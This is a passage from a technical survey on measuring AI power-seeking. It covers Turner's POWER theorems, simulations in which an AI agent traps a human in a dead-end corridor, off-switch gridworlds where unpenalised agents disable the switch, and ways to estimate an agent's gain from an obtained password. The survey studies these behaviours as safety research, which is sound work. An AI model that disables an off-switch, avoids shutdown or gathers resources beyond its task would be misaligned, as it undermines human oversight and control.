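The dead end and the right room have equal value on average when one goal in seven favours the dead end. If those goals offer a reward of 100 instead of 1, one in 601 is enough. Reward functions have no natural scale, so an evaluator who averages over several has to decide how much each should count.

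### Counting permutations

Turner and colleagues wanted a sense in which the right room offers more than the dead end, whatever D is. They compared each distribution with its permutations, the distributions you get by swapping rewards among states. The set of all permutations of D is its orbit. Under their definition, which they compare to a vote, state A has at least as much POWER as state B "for most distributions" if, in every orbit, at least as many members give A strictly more POWER as give B strictly more.

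Suppose D contains a single goal that rewards only one state. The example has eight states: the starting point, the dead end, and an entrance and two spots in each room. The orbit therefore has eight members, one for each state that could receive the reward. Two of them give the right room more POWER than the dead end, one gives the dead end more, and the other five give both 0. The right room therefore has more POWER for most of the orbit, where "most" means at least half of the members that give the two options different POWER. A tie is enough to satisfy this definition, so it also holds between the two rooms, where two members give each room more POWER than the other.

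Their Proposition 6.6 gives a condition under which A has at least as much POWER as B for most distributions, at every discount rate. An option here is a record of how often the agent would visit each state under some policy. The condition is that swapping certain pairs of states turns every option in B that could be uniquely best for some goal into an option the agent has in A. If A also has an option left over that could be uniquely best for some goal, B does not have at least as much POWER as A for most distributions.

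Each spot in the left room has a matching spot in the right room. Everything the agent can do on the left has a counterpart on the right, where it can also settle at the second spot. If a distribution gives the left room more POWER, we can exchange the rewards of the matching spots. The right room then offers at least as much as the left room did before, and the left room offers no more than the right room did, so the right room now has more POWER. Every distribution that favours the left room therefore has its own partner that favours the right room, so the distributions favouring the left can never outnumber those favouring the right.

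The proposition applies only to pairs of states. Most distributions give the dead end no more POWER than the left room, and most give the left room no more than the right. But the two majorities may contain different distributions, so it doesn't follow that most distributions produce the whole ranking.

The vote also counts every permutation equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others in practice, since AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Thorstad argues that an agent that values shutdown most will shut down, even if most permutations of its values would lead it to do something else. He rejects the reply that such an agent is just lucky because it could easily have had one of the other permutations. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and says he could not easily have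 had these values the other way round. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of permutations that favour a crime, but it does little to make him more likely to commit one.

This is a good objection to using the vote to predict what an agent will do. It is less of a problem for using POWER to measure what an agent could do, as long as the evaluator has a reason for choosing the goals in D.

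Thorstad's other example replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, and the theorems then favour entering it. One could object that a sophisticated agent would value all these states about equally and treat Dreamland much like being shut down, but that objection no longer relies on the number of states.

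Turner discusses a worry he once shared in *MDPs are not subjective*. If someone can simply decide that a dead end is really a million states that look alike, the results seem to depend on how one chooses to describe the world. He answers that the task's dynamics and the designers' encoding of the agent's observations and actions determine what the states are. Pac-Man's game-over screen is not really five googolplex different states, and if it were, optimal agents really would tend to die. This answers the question of how many states there are, but it doesn't show that a goal is equally likely to favour any of them, an assumption that Dreamland calls into question.

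The encoding can also make POWER useless. In an objection that Turner quotes, a student describes every action in a blog that no one reads. If the state includes the blog, no two sequences of actions lead to the same state, and all states have equal POWER. Something similar would happen with a language-model agent if the state were its full transcript and each possible transcript had its own independent reward. In a deterministic environment, the agent would always have the same number of possible next messages, so deleting its files or losing its password would not reduce its POWER. An evaluator can avoid this by defining goals in terms of features people might care about, such as whether a program works or how much money is in an account.

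### Choosing goals for a real agent

If an agent can do everything in one situation that it can in another, and more, then it has at least as much POWER in the first under any distribution of goals. Adding a permission that the agent is free to ignore roughly fits this pattern. Tarsney proves a related result, that an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose a strictly larger set of options. But he concedes that real choices rarely fit this pattern, because most close off some possibilities while opening others.

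In those cases, an evaluator might try to choose a distribution that expresses complete ignorance. Tarsney imposes three conditions: the distribution must not favour any outcome over another, rule out any set of goals in advance, or give any probability to an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. These conditions still leave many situations unranked. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In situation A, an agent can eliminate one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. In situation B, it can raise the chance of one outcome to 1/4, leaving the other nine at 1/12 each.

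An agent that is happy with everything except one outcome prefers A, where it is certain to be satisfied, to B, where its chance is 11/12. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers B, where its chance is 1/4, to A, where its chance is 1/9. Distributions that meet Tarsney's conditions can come arbitrarily close to containing only the first kind of agent, or only the second. Whether A or B gives more power therefore depends on whether the agent is easy or hard to please, and we can't infer that from not knowing its goals.

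Evidence about the agent can narrow the range of goals. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) use the training-compatible goal set, which contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the video game CoinRun, the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so the set includes both reaching the coin and reaching the end. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent has learned a goal from this set and that each goal in it is equally likely. They then consider a new situation where the agent can choose to shut down. They prove that, if the discount rate is high enough, at least n goals favour avoiding shutdown for every goal that favours shutting down, where n is the number of states that the agent could reach and keep returning to.

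The proof also assumes that the agent can't get from the new situation to any state it visited in training. Its behaviour in training then places no limits on the rewards it might assign to the new states, so one can permute those rewards freely. This assumption is probably too strong, since an agent that has learned not to break vases in one house is likely to have some tendency not to break them in the next. Still, removing goals that conflict with an agent's observed behaviour is a reasonable first step.

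An evaluator could also draw goals for a software agent from the tasks that its users set. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, study how much power people keep when they work with an AI. In their framework, a distribution over a person's possible goals can similarly represent the frequencies in deployment logs, or it can represent an observer's ignorance. But a log of ordinary tasks will contain few of the goals that make people worry about power-seeking.

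The average gain from a resource can depend heavily on the mix of goals. Suppose an agent finds an administrator password that raises its chance of success from 80% to 82% at ordinary tasks and from 5% to 60% at goals that involve theft. Its average chance of success rises by about 5 percentage points if 95% of the goals are ordinary tasks, but by 28.5 points if half are. Reporting the two groups separately is more informative than giving either average. The evaluator should also choose the goals before testing, because it would be easy to find a set afterwards that makes the gain look large or small.

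Using chances of success also solves the problem of scale. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, do something similar in a measure of human power. For each goal g, they estimate C(g), the discounted probability that a person would achieve it if they tried. This is always between 0 and 1, so no goal can dominate because its rewards are large. They then combine the goals as follows:

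Individual power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

They derive this form from a list of conditions and suggest 2 as a natural value for ζ (zeta). One condition is that adding an impossible goal should not change a person's power, though it would lower a plain average. Another is that reliable success should count for more than uncertain success. Suppose one person can achieve either of two goals for certain but has no chance at two others, while a second person has an even chance at each of the four. A plain average gives both 1/2. With ζ = 2, the first person has 1 bit of power and the second has 0.

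But their formula gives every goal on the list equal weight. If an evaluator splits one achievable goal into ten similar ones, that goal counts ten times, so a version of the Dreamland problem remains.

### Separating gains in skill from gains in position

POWER assumes that the agent acts optimally, which can lead to odd results. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy would have you choose a winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery. They therefore define bounded POWER, a version for limited agents. It uses a function, pol, that takes a goal and returns the best policy the agent knows of for achieving it. Bounded POWER is the average reward per step that these policies would earn from the next step on. For a language-model agent, an evaluator could estimate it by giving the agent each goal as an instruction and measuring how well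 it does.

They illustrate the difference with an agent that has 10^(10^10) actions. Half of them take it left and half take it right. On the left, half of the actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third final state, one leads to a fourth, and all the others lead to a fifth. An agent that explores at random will soon learn how to reach the first, second and fifth states, but it is extremely unlikely to find the two actions that lead to the third and fourth in any reasonable time.

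The table gives bounded POWER with uniform rewards and a discount rate of 1, so that only the final state matters.

| What the agent knows | At the start | After going left | After going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Everything except the hidden actions | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Everything | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

An agent that hasn't found the hidden actions has more bounded POWER on the left, where it can choose between two final states, than on the right, where it can reliably reach only one. An optimal agent has more on the right, where it can choose between three final states. So even in the same environment, power-seeking means going left for the first agent and right for the optimal one.

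In the first column, bounded POWER rises from 1/2 to 3/4 to 5/6 as the agent learns, even though the agent stays at the start. The agent can do more, but it hasn't acquired any resources.

An evaluator who ignores learning can easily mistake it for acquisition. Suppose an untrained agent is tested at the start and gets 1/2. It then learns everything except the hidden actions and goes left, and a second test gives 2/3. The whole rise of 1/6 came from learning. At the earlier level of skill, going left makes no difference to bounded POWER, and at the later level it reduces bounded POWER from 3/4 to 2/3, because the agent gives up the fifth final state. To measure how much an agent gains by moving, an evaluator has to use the same pol in both places.

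For a language-model agent, this means running the same model with the same instructions and memory from both situations. The line between the agent and its situation isn't always obvious. An agent that reads a password and remembers it has gained knowledge, but if it saves the password to a file that it will read next time, the gain is in its situation. One way to tell is to put a fresh copy of the original agent in the new situation and see whether it can do more there than in the old one.

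The evaluator still has to decide which skill level to use. For the agent that took over the planet but kept making ten paperclips a day, the gain is large only with a policy that is skilled enough to run the conglomerate but not skilled enough to seize it.

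## Computing the measures in small and simulated worlds

If an environment has few states and known rules, an evaluator can compute POWER to any accuracy. The evaluator draws a reward function from D, finds V\* for every state by value iteration, subtracts the present reward and rescales, then averages the results over many such draws.

### Solving one goal at a time

Suppose three cells lie in a row, and at each step the agent can stay or move to a neighbouring cell. Let γ be 0.9. The table gives two made-up draws of the rewards, with the rescaled result for each starting cell.

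| Rewards (left, middle, right) | From the left | From the middle | From the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.860 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.6 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.730 |
| Average | 0.830 | 0.850 | 0.815 |

In the first draw, the best plan is to go to the right cell and stay there. An agent that starts on the left collects 0.2 now, 0.5 in the middle and then 0.9 forever, so V\* is 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.81 × 9 = 7.94. Subtracting the immediate 0.2 and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives 0.86. The middle cell has the highest average because it is never more than one step from the best reward.

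The evaluator compares actions by looking up the POWER of the states they lead to. By these figures, an agent in the right cell gains 0.035 POWER by moving to the middle instead of staying. The own-goal measure takes less computation because it uses only one reward function and one run of value iteration.

Two draws are far too few. In the dead end from the earlier example, where the agent gets one random reward forever, 1,000 draws estimate the POWER of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.009. An error that large could hide the difference between two neighbouring states, which is at most 0.01 at γ = 0.99 if the agent can move freely between them. Using the same reward functions for both states solves this problem. The difference is then at most 0.01 in each draw, so its standard error after 1,000 draws is below 0.0004.

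The total work is roughly the product of the number of reward functions, passes of value iteration, states, actions, and possible outcomes per action. For a maze with 31 cells, five actions and no randomness, cutting the error to a thousandth of its initial size at γ = 0.99 takes 688 passes. Running 1,000 reward functions therefore requires about 107 million small calculations, which a laptop can do in seconds.

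The method breaks down when there are too many states. A constructed world in which an agent controls 30 on-off switches and can flip one per step has about a billion states, and the same computation would take around nine months at a billion calculations a second. With 40 switches it would take nearly 1,000 years, and a software agent's file system holds far more than 40 bits.

### Mapping POWER in a maze

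In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) used a maze of this size, with 31 open cells on a 7×7 grid. They drew each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1 and coloured each cell by its POWER.

At a discount rate of 0.01, the agent gives almost no weight to rewards beyond its next step. POWER was highest at junctions, where the agent can choose among several cells, and lowest at dead ends. A junction's position in the maze made little difference. At high discount rates, POWER was concentrated in the few cells near the centre, because a patient agent benefits from being close to all the other cells. A junction near the edge may be ten steps from the best reward, while one near the centre is never more than seven steps away. The same shift appeared on an irregular grid with 220 cells.

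These maps match the intuition that a well-connected position is powerful. But each map's colours are scaled to its own lowest and highest values, so a bright centre's value may be only slightly higher than those around it. At γ = 0.99, it can exceed the values of adjacent cells by at most 0.01.

### Two agents with unrelated goals

Harris and simonsdsuo then put two agents in the same world, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI. POWER is hard to define here because each agent's best policy depends on the other's, and there may be several pairs of policies in which neither agent could do better by changing its own. Harris and simonsdsuo avoided this problem by having the agents learn in turn.

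For each pair of reward functions, the human learns the best policy while the AI moves at random. The AI then learns the best response to the human's policy, which stays fixed. This reflects the assumption that an AI would learn so much faster than people that human behavior would seem fixed by comparison. Each agent's POWER at a joint position is the average rescaled value it gets when both follow these policies. The AI's POWER is therefore optimal, while the human's is closer to bounded POWER, since the human's policy is suited to a world without a capable AI.

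The first test used a 3×3 grid, where the two agents have 81 possible joint positions. When the agents had identical goals, their POWER was identical at every joint position. When their goals were unrelated, the correlation between their POWER across positions was about −0.5, so positions that were good for one agent tended to be bad for the other. The agents then received identical rewards in some draws and unrelated rewards in the rest, to test how much agreement would remove the conflict. The correlation reached zero when the rewards were identical in about 20% of draws, although a different way of mixing the goals could give a different figure.

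The maze has 961 joint positions. With unrelated goals and a discount rate of 0.1, the human's POWER in one corridor cell was 0.680 when the AI stood in a corridor and 0.653 when it stood at a junction. The AI's own POWER depended very little on where the human was.

The agents could pass through each other in these runs. In other runs, they could not occupy the same cell, which left 930 joint positions. The correlations between the two agents' POWER were as follows.

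| Discount rate | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Short-sighted agents both have less POWER when they are adjacent because they get in each other's way. This shared interest in keeping apart makes the correlation less negative. For far-sighted agents, the rule makes the correlation more negative because the AI can trap the human in a dead-end corridor at the upper right of the maze. The AI's POWER was highest when the human was in that corridor and the AI was close enough to block the exit. Harris and simonsdsuo noticed that this effect appeared fairly abruptly as they raised the discount rate above 0.9.

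They use the term "instrumental misalignment-by-default" for the tendency of agents with unrelated final goals to compete over useful positions. The experiments show that this can happen, but much of the effect comes from how they chose the goals. Each reward belongs to a pair of positions, so whenever the AI moves, the human faces a new set of rewards. If each agent cared only about its own position and could walk through the other, neither agent's POWER would depend on where the other stood, and the correlation across all 961 positions would be exactly zero. The correlations of −0.54 and −0.32 therefore both depend on each agent having goals about where the other one is.

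Such goals are not absurd, since people care what others do with a shared world. But the clearest evidence that the agents compete over space, the change from −0.32 to −0.45 when they can block each other, also comes from runs with the same kind of goals.

The assumption that the human never adapts also favours the AI. A person trapped in a corridor once would probably avoid it afterwards. In early tests, the human was easier to exploit if the AI had followed a fixed routine while the human was learning, instead of moving at random. The two researchers describe their results as existence proofs based on a handful of examples, and they released their software, POWERplay, so that others could test more cases.

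The correlations also describe the value of positions, not what agents did. None of the agents received a reward for having POWER. An AI with a particular goal would block the corridor only if that helped it achieve the goal.

### The off-switch and four other tasks

Earlier experiments had used differences in attainable value to change an agent's behaviour. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, tested attainable utility preservation, which penalises an agent for changing its ability to achieve auxiliary goals, in five small gridworlds. In each one, the agent could earn a reward of 1 for its task but might also cause a side effect that its reward didn't mention:

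- pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner;
- bumping into a person who is pacing back and forth;
- disabling an off-switch that would otherwise end the run after two steps;
- rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, for which it gets the reward, and then putting it back;
- stopping a pallet from reaching a person.

The auxiliary goals were 30 reward functions that assigned random numbers to states. The agent learned its attainable value for each of them by trial and error in 6,000 practice runs. Most versions of the agent then used these values to plan nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world. The table lists the tasks on which each version did not get the best outcome.

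| Version | Tasks failed |
|---|---|
| Full method, planning ahead | None |
| Full method, comparing one step only | Off-switch |
| Counts only decreases in value | Off-switch |
| Compares with the starting state | Off-switch, pallet |
| Compares with never having acted | Vase |
| Relative reachability, an older method | Off-switch, vase |
| No penalty | Crate, person, off-switch |

The off-switch task is the most relevant to power. The one-step version fails on it because, as in the earlier example, the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. For a goal of staying switched on, Turner and colleagues put the one-step difference at 1, whereas a comparison that continues until after shutdown gives 250 at their discount rate of 0.996. Counting only decreases also fails, because avoiding shutdown makes the agent more able to achieve its goals, so a measure of power has to count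 increases.

A baseline in which the agent never acted also works poorly once the agent has done something useful. In that baseline, the vase falls off the belt and breaks. After the agent rescues the vase and collects its reward, it can therefore avoid further penalties by putting the vase back on the belt.

The one-step version left the off-switch alone once the penalty weight exceeded 1, but it also no longer reached the goal in any task that had one. Reaching the goal ends the run and reduces all the auxiliary values to zero, so the agent receives a reward of 1 and a penalty equal to the weight.

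On the same task, which was its only test, the own-goal formula needed a weight just above 0.125. The two formulas divide the penalty by different things, so this isn't necessarily an eightfold improvement. The task also can't show whether the agent would still do useful work, because the switch blocks the way to the goal. An agent that leaves the switch alone can't finish, and one that does nothing gets the best possible result.

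On the crate task, five random auxiliary goals were enough for the method to work. Turner and colleagues took this as evidence that abilities rise and fall together, since otherwise they would have needed an enormous number of goals before finding one that happened to protect the crate.

### Learned values in SafeLife

The next test used SafeLife, a video game based on Conway's Game of Life, where each cell on a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. A small disturbance can therefore spread a long way. The SafeLife agent walks around the grid creating or destroying cells. Turner and colleagues estimated that the earlier gridworlds had dozens of states and SafeLife had billions. The SafeLife figure seems low, because the agent sees a 25×25-cell window, which would allow about 10^188 patterns if each cell could only be alive or dead.

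Nobody can solve such a world exactly, so the experiment used neural networks to estimate attainable value. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps and recorded what it saw. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and reconstruct it, reduced each view to a single number, which became the auxiliary reward. Over the next million steps, a second network learned the action values for this reward. The agent then trained for 3.9 million steps on its task reward minus the penalty, while the penalty weight rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

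The main baseline was an agent trained by the same algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), without a penalty. Both agents earned rewards for adding grey cells in marked areas or for removing red ones. Side effects were changes to green patterns, which the task reward ignored. Turner and colleagues generated sets of eight levels, usually four sets per task, and trained each agent five times on each set.

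| Task | Reward relative to PPO | Side effects relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Adding cells, easier levels | Higher | 28% |
| Adding cells, more green patterns | Lower | 63% |
| Adding cells, with new cells appearing at random | 111% | 39% |
| Removing cells | About equal | About 75% |

They also tried a simpler penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. It worked well when little moved on its own, and on the removal task it prevented more damage than the learned penalty. But when new cells appeared at random, the agent with the simpler penalty wandered erratically and usually earned nothing. Using a random formula instead of the autoencoder for the auxiliary reward also worked on that task, cutting side effects by 48%, but it helped only slightly on the others.

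The size of the benefit is uncertain. When Turner and colleagues varied the settings on the easier levels, the default version had just over half the side effects of PPO, up from 28% in the main experiment. When every run used a new level, the benefit was smaller still. The best version that kept PPO's reward scored 3.95 for side effects, against 5.04 for PPO.

A stranger result came from adding auxiliary goals, which had helped in the small gridworlds:

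| Auxiliary goals | Task reward | Side-effect score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9 | 2.19 |
| 2 | 29.6 | 2.42 |
| 4 | 9.6 | 3.77 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 1.27 |

With eight goals, the agent did almost nothing and so caused almost no damage. With four, it earned less than a third of the reward and did more damage than with one. Turner and colleagues could not explain this. The autoencoder in these runs reduced each view to one number, so the extra networks seem to have learned values for essentially the same goal. If so, averaging several estimates of one quantity should have made the penalty more reliable, and the agent's poor performance is a reason to distrust the estimates.

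SafeLife therefore shows that a penalty based on learned values can reduce side effects in a world too large to solve. It is much weaker evidence that the learned values were accurate, because the scores measure what happened to the green patterns, and the penalty may have helped for other reasons. Turner and colleagues suggest that it may have acted as an extra training signal, since the penalised agent sometimes learned its task faster. The levels also had no off-switch and no resources to collect, so the experiment did not test whether the estimates would detect a gain in power. The run that used the main reward as its auxiliary goal did not test this either, because it kept the older formula, which penalises losses as well as gains.

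*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) adapts attainable utility preservation to agents that can't observe the whole state and must rely on their beliefs about it. The adapted measure is one of five parts of the agent's objective. The other four cover deference to people, keeping the off-switch usable, truthfulness and the task itself. The parts are weighted so that a higher-ranked one always outweighs the lower ones. Nayebi proves guarantees that such an agent will remain open to correction, and the proof for longer tasks allows for a stated amount of error in each learned part.

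To use a guarantee of this kind, an evaluator has to know how large the error is, which can't be determined from side-effect scores. In a world as small as the 31-cell maze, the evaluator can measure the error directly by training a network to estimate attainable value and comparing its estimates with the exact values.

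## Estimating attainable value when the best policy cannot be computed

When an agent works on a real computer or the web, its environment is too complicated for anyone to compute exact values to check an estimate against. Suppose an AI agent that maintains a company's website obtains the password to the company's cloud account while fixing a bug. The password probably lets the agent do more. To find out how much more, an evaluator has to estimate the agent's attainable value with and without the password.

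### Why optimal value is out of reach

Value iteration requires the transition probabilities, and here the evaluator doesn't know them. They depend on the code of every program the agent can call and on how people answer its emails. The agent also sees only part of the state, such as a screen or the output of a command, so its best next action can depend on everything it has seen. The set of actions is also enormous. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), a language model can write 10^100 different 20-token commands. A task may take hundreds of commands, and an early mistake may matter only at the end.

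An evaluator who doesn't know the rules can learn about them by trying actions, but the number of trials grows quickly. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a proof that no method can reliably estimate optimal action values to within an error of ε (epsilon) in every environment with fewer than about

S × A / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

trials, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and a trial means taking one action once. The same minimum applies to finding a policy whose value is within ε of the optimum. For the 31-cell maze with five actions, γ = 0.99 and an error of 1 on a scale that runs to 100, the formula gives 155 million trials. For the constructed world of 40 on-off switches, it gives about 4 × 10^19. These are worst-case figures, and real software has regularities that a clever method could exploit,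 but they show why brute force fails.

*Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) explains that an algorithm that finds a near-optimal policy yields an estimate of optimal value only if a second procedure evaluates that policy, and the evaluation takes more trials.

### Bounds from below and above

Evaluating a given policy by averaging over repeated runs is much easier than finding the best one. If each run either succeeds or fails, about 96 runs are enough to estimate the success rate to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, however many states the world has.

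The true success rate of any policy the evaluator can run is a lower bound on optimal value, because the best policy does at least as well. The rate measured over a set of runs can still exceed the optimum by luck. Stopping runs at a time limit lowers the estimate if rewards can't be negative.

Upper bounds come from making the problem easier and solving the easier version exactly. One method, which *Lookahead-Bounded Q-Learning* (2020) uses, is to give the planner all the chance outcomes in advance. The evaluator draws one possible set of outcomes, finds the best plan given that set, and records its reward. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Sampled Information Relaxation Dual Bounds* (2017) also explains that averaging these rewards over many draws gives an upper bound, because a planner with this information can always do at least as well as one without it.

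Upper bounds computed by giving a planner future outcomes in advance can be very loose. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for guessing a coin toss correctly and 0 otherwise. Its optimal value is 0.5, but a planner given the result in advance always earns 1. Subtracting a penalty for this foreknowledge can tighten the bound. The penalty is the value of what actually happens after an action minus the average value of what might have happened. It is 0.5 for a correct guess and −0.5 for a wrong one, so the adjusted rewards are 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and 0 + 0.5 = 0.5, and the bound falls to the optimal value of 0.5. For a planner without this information, the penalties average to zero, so the bound never falls below the optimal value.

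To calculate the ideal charge, the evaluator would already need to know the optimal values. A rough estimate of them still gives a valid bound, but a looser one. If the evaluator mistakenly thinks that a correct guess is worth 0.6, the charge for it is 0.3 and the bound is 0.7.

This method is hard to use with a language-model agent. An evaluator could make the problem easier by putting the contents of every relevant file into the agent's instructions, but the agent might still use them badly. Its score would be a lower bound on the optimal value of the easier problem, and could be above or below the optimal value of the original problem. Simple upper limits are often more useful. If the cloud account can spend only $500, no policy can buy more than $500 of computing time through it.

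### Why two lower bounds don't bound the gain

Suppose the website agent achieves a certain goal in 30% of runs without the password and 55% with it. Its success rate rises by 0.25, but these rates are only lower bounds on the optimal values, so the optimal value could change by anything from −0.45 to 0.70. It would rise by 0.70 if the best policy succeeded 30% of the time without the password and always with it, and fall by 0.45 if the best policy always succeeded without the password but only 55% of the time with it.

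Bounding the change requires an upper bound for each situation as well. If L₁ and U₁ are the lower and upper bounds before the acquisition, and L₂ and U₂ are the bounds after it, then

L₂ − U₁ ≤ change in optimal value ≤ U₂ − L₁

With upper bounds of 0.80 before and 0.95 after, the change lies between −0.25 and 0.65, which is still too wide to be useful. A gain is certain only if L₂ is above U₁, which will rarely happen when the agent obtained the resource by its own efforts, because the optimal value beforehand already included the chance of getting it.

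The rise of 0.25 is still a good estimate of how much the password increases this particular agent's success rate. The average rise over a set of goals is an estimate of the change in bounded POWER.

### The bias from choosing the best score

An evaluator might try to get closer to optimal value by testing several policies and reporting the highest score. For a language-model agent, the policies could differ in their prompts, tools or models. If the evaluator has only a few runs of each policy, the highest score will tend to overestimate that policy's value.

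Suppose ten policies each have a true success rate of 0.5, and the evaluator tests each one 20 times. The standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) = 0.112. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest score averages about 0.67, even though every policy's true rate is 0.5. With a hundred policies, the highest draw averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a score of about 0.78. (The exact figure is 0.77, because scores from 20 runs don't quite follow a bell curve.)

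This bias can make an agent appear to gain power whenever it gains options, whether or not they are useful. If the agent has ten policies to choose from without the password and a hundred with it, its apparent value rises by about 0.1, even if the ninety new policies are no better than the old ones. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same upward bias in Q-learning, a standard algorithm that takes the maximum over noisy estimates of action values.

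The remedy is to choose the policy on one set of runs and score it on another. In this example, the winner's score on 20 new runs averages 0.5, which is correct. When policies differ, the new score tends to underestimate the best policy's value. Suppose one of the ten policies succeeds 70% of the time and the rest succeed half the time. The better policy wins on the first 20 runs only about 61% of the time. The winner's score averages 0.73 on those runs and 0.62 on new runs. The 0.62 average is a valid lower bound on the true best of 0.70.

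A similar bias arises when evaluators give credit for a single success. According to *AgentPRM* (2025), a common way to label an agent's actions is to run the agent several times after each one and set the action's value to 1 if any run succeeds. If the agent succeeds 10% of the time after an action, that action would get this label 57% of the time with eight runs and 81% with sixteen.

The difference can be noticeable even with a few attempts. In *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out*, Chai, Kong and colleagues (2026) trained agents to operate phones and computers through their screens. On one set of new tasks, an agent succeeded in 52% of attempts but solved 62% of the tasks at least once in four attempts. The higher figure is the right one if the agent will get four attempts and can tell when it has succeeded. A comparison of two situations has to use the same number of attempts in both.

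### Estimating the best value without finding the best policy

*Sublinear Optimal Policy Value Estimation in Contextual Bandits* (Kong, Valiant and Brunskill, 2019) showed that one can sometimes estimate how well the best policy does without finding it first.

Kong and colleagues studied a one-step problem called a contextual bandit. In each round, the decision-maker sees a list of d numbers describing the case, chooses one of K actions and receives a reward. For example, a website might use what it knows about a visitor's taste in jokes to choose which of ten jokes to show. They assumed that the expected reward of each action is a weighted sum of the d numbers plus a constant, with separate weights for each action. Learning the best policy means learning all the weights, which takes at least about d samples per action, but estimating how well that policy would do takes only about √d.

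If the d numbers describing each case are jointly normal, so are the expected rewards of the K actions. The value of the best policy is the average of the largest expected reward, so it depends on the weights only through the means, variances and covariances of those rewards. With 10 actions and 2,000 numbers per case, there are 20,000 weights but only 65 of these summaries (10 means, 10 variances and 45 covariances).

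If the d numbers are independent and equally spread, each variance is the sum of the squares of an action's weights. One can estimate this sum without estimating any single weight. For two samples of the same action, the product of their rewards times the dot product of their d numbers is, on average, exactly the sum of squares. The estimate from any one pair is extremely noisy, but n samples contain n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the average over all pairs becomes accurate once n is well above √d.

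Kong and colleagues tested the method on joke ratings from 48,447 people. The best policy of this kind had an average rating of 2.98 on a scale from 0 to 5, and the method came within about 0.1 of this after 500 cases. A second test involved choosing one of five doses of a chemical to stop cancer cells from growing. About 500 samples per dose gave an accurate estimate, while a standard learning algorithm still hadn't found a good policy after 20,000 rounds, even though always choosing the highest dose was nearly optimal.

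The reduction in samples depends on the structure of the problem. Kong and colleagues note that if the actions have nothing in common and there is no information about the case, estimating the best value takes as many samples as finding the best action. Lee, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Optimal Policy Value in General Linear Contextual Bandits*, proved that the same is true of contextual bandits without suitable structure. They also extended the √d result beyond normal distributions, but the number of samples in their guarantee grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. For practical use, they recommend a method that needs less computation and estimates an upper bound on the best value, again from about √d samples.

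Lee and colleagues propose an application that is close to the question of resource acquisition. A hospital could use the upper bound to test whether adding more ambitious treatments to a limited set would improve results, before learning which patients should get them. The hospital would in effect be measuring the value of new options without learning to use them.

The results would be very useful if they applied to the website agent, but they cover only single decisions with rewards that follow a simple formula. An agent with a cloud password makes a long series of decisions, and each one affects the situations it faces later.

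### How accurate learned values are

A third substitute for exact calculation is a model trained to predict value, often called a critic. Unlike the average of many runs, its prediction can be too high or too low even with unlimited computing power, and usually the only way to tell which is to run the agent.

Recent tests on language models give reason for caution about trained critics. In *Hista and Numca*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected about 5,000 half-finished solutions to mathematics problems by a small language model and estimated the true value of each by having the model finish it 20 times. A critic trained in the standard way had an average error of 0.161, compared with 0.164 for the model's average success rate on the whole problem, which ignores the half-finished solution. Some of this error comes from the reference values, since an estimate from 20 runs can easily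 be off by 0.1, but the critic's predictions were also nearly identical to the problem averages.

This failure would be hard to notice in ordinary use, because the critic correctly rates easy problems above hard ones. But it would ruin a measurement of resource acquisition. If a critic gives the website agent the same value at every point in a task, the estimated gain from the password is zero.

Larger critics don't necessarily help. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, trained critics with between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters, also on mathematics, and the error stayed about the same. They got better results from a critic that writes out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10. When choosing the better of two possible next steps, it was right 71% of the time, against 60% for the usual kind of critic. With eight possible steps, it was right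 33% of the time, against 20% for the usual kind and 12.5% for guessing.

Shan and colleagues also asked GPT-5, a much stronger model than the one being evaluated, to predict the weaker model's chance of success. Its typical error was about 0.36, even when it was given the weaker model's size and average score. An 8-billion-parameter critic trained for the purpose had a typical error of about 0.23. Value depends on what the particular agent will do next, and a stronger model can't necessarily predict where a weaker one will go wrong.

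The evidence is mixed on whether a critic's errors grow in situations unlike its training data. Shan and colleagues found that the reasoning critic's mean squared error rose from 0.053 on familiar problems to 0.080 on a different set of mathematics problems, but fell to 0.025 on harder competition problems and 0.030 on science questions. The error on competition problems is probably low because the model rarely solves them, so predicting failure is usually right.

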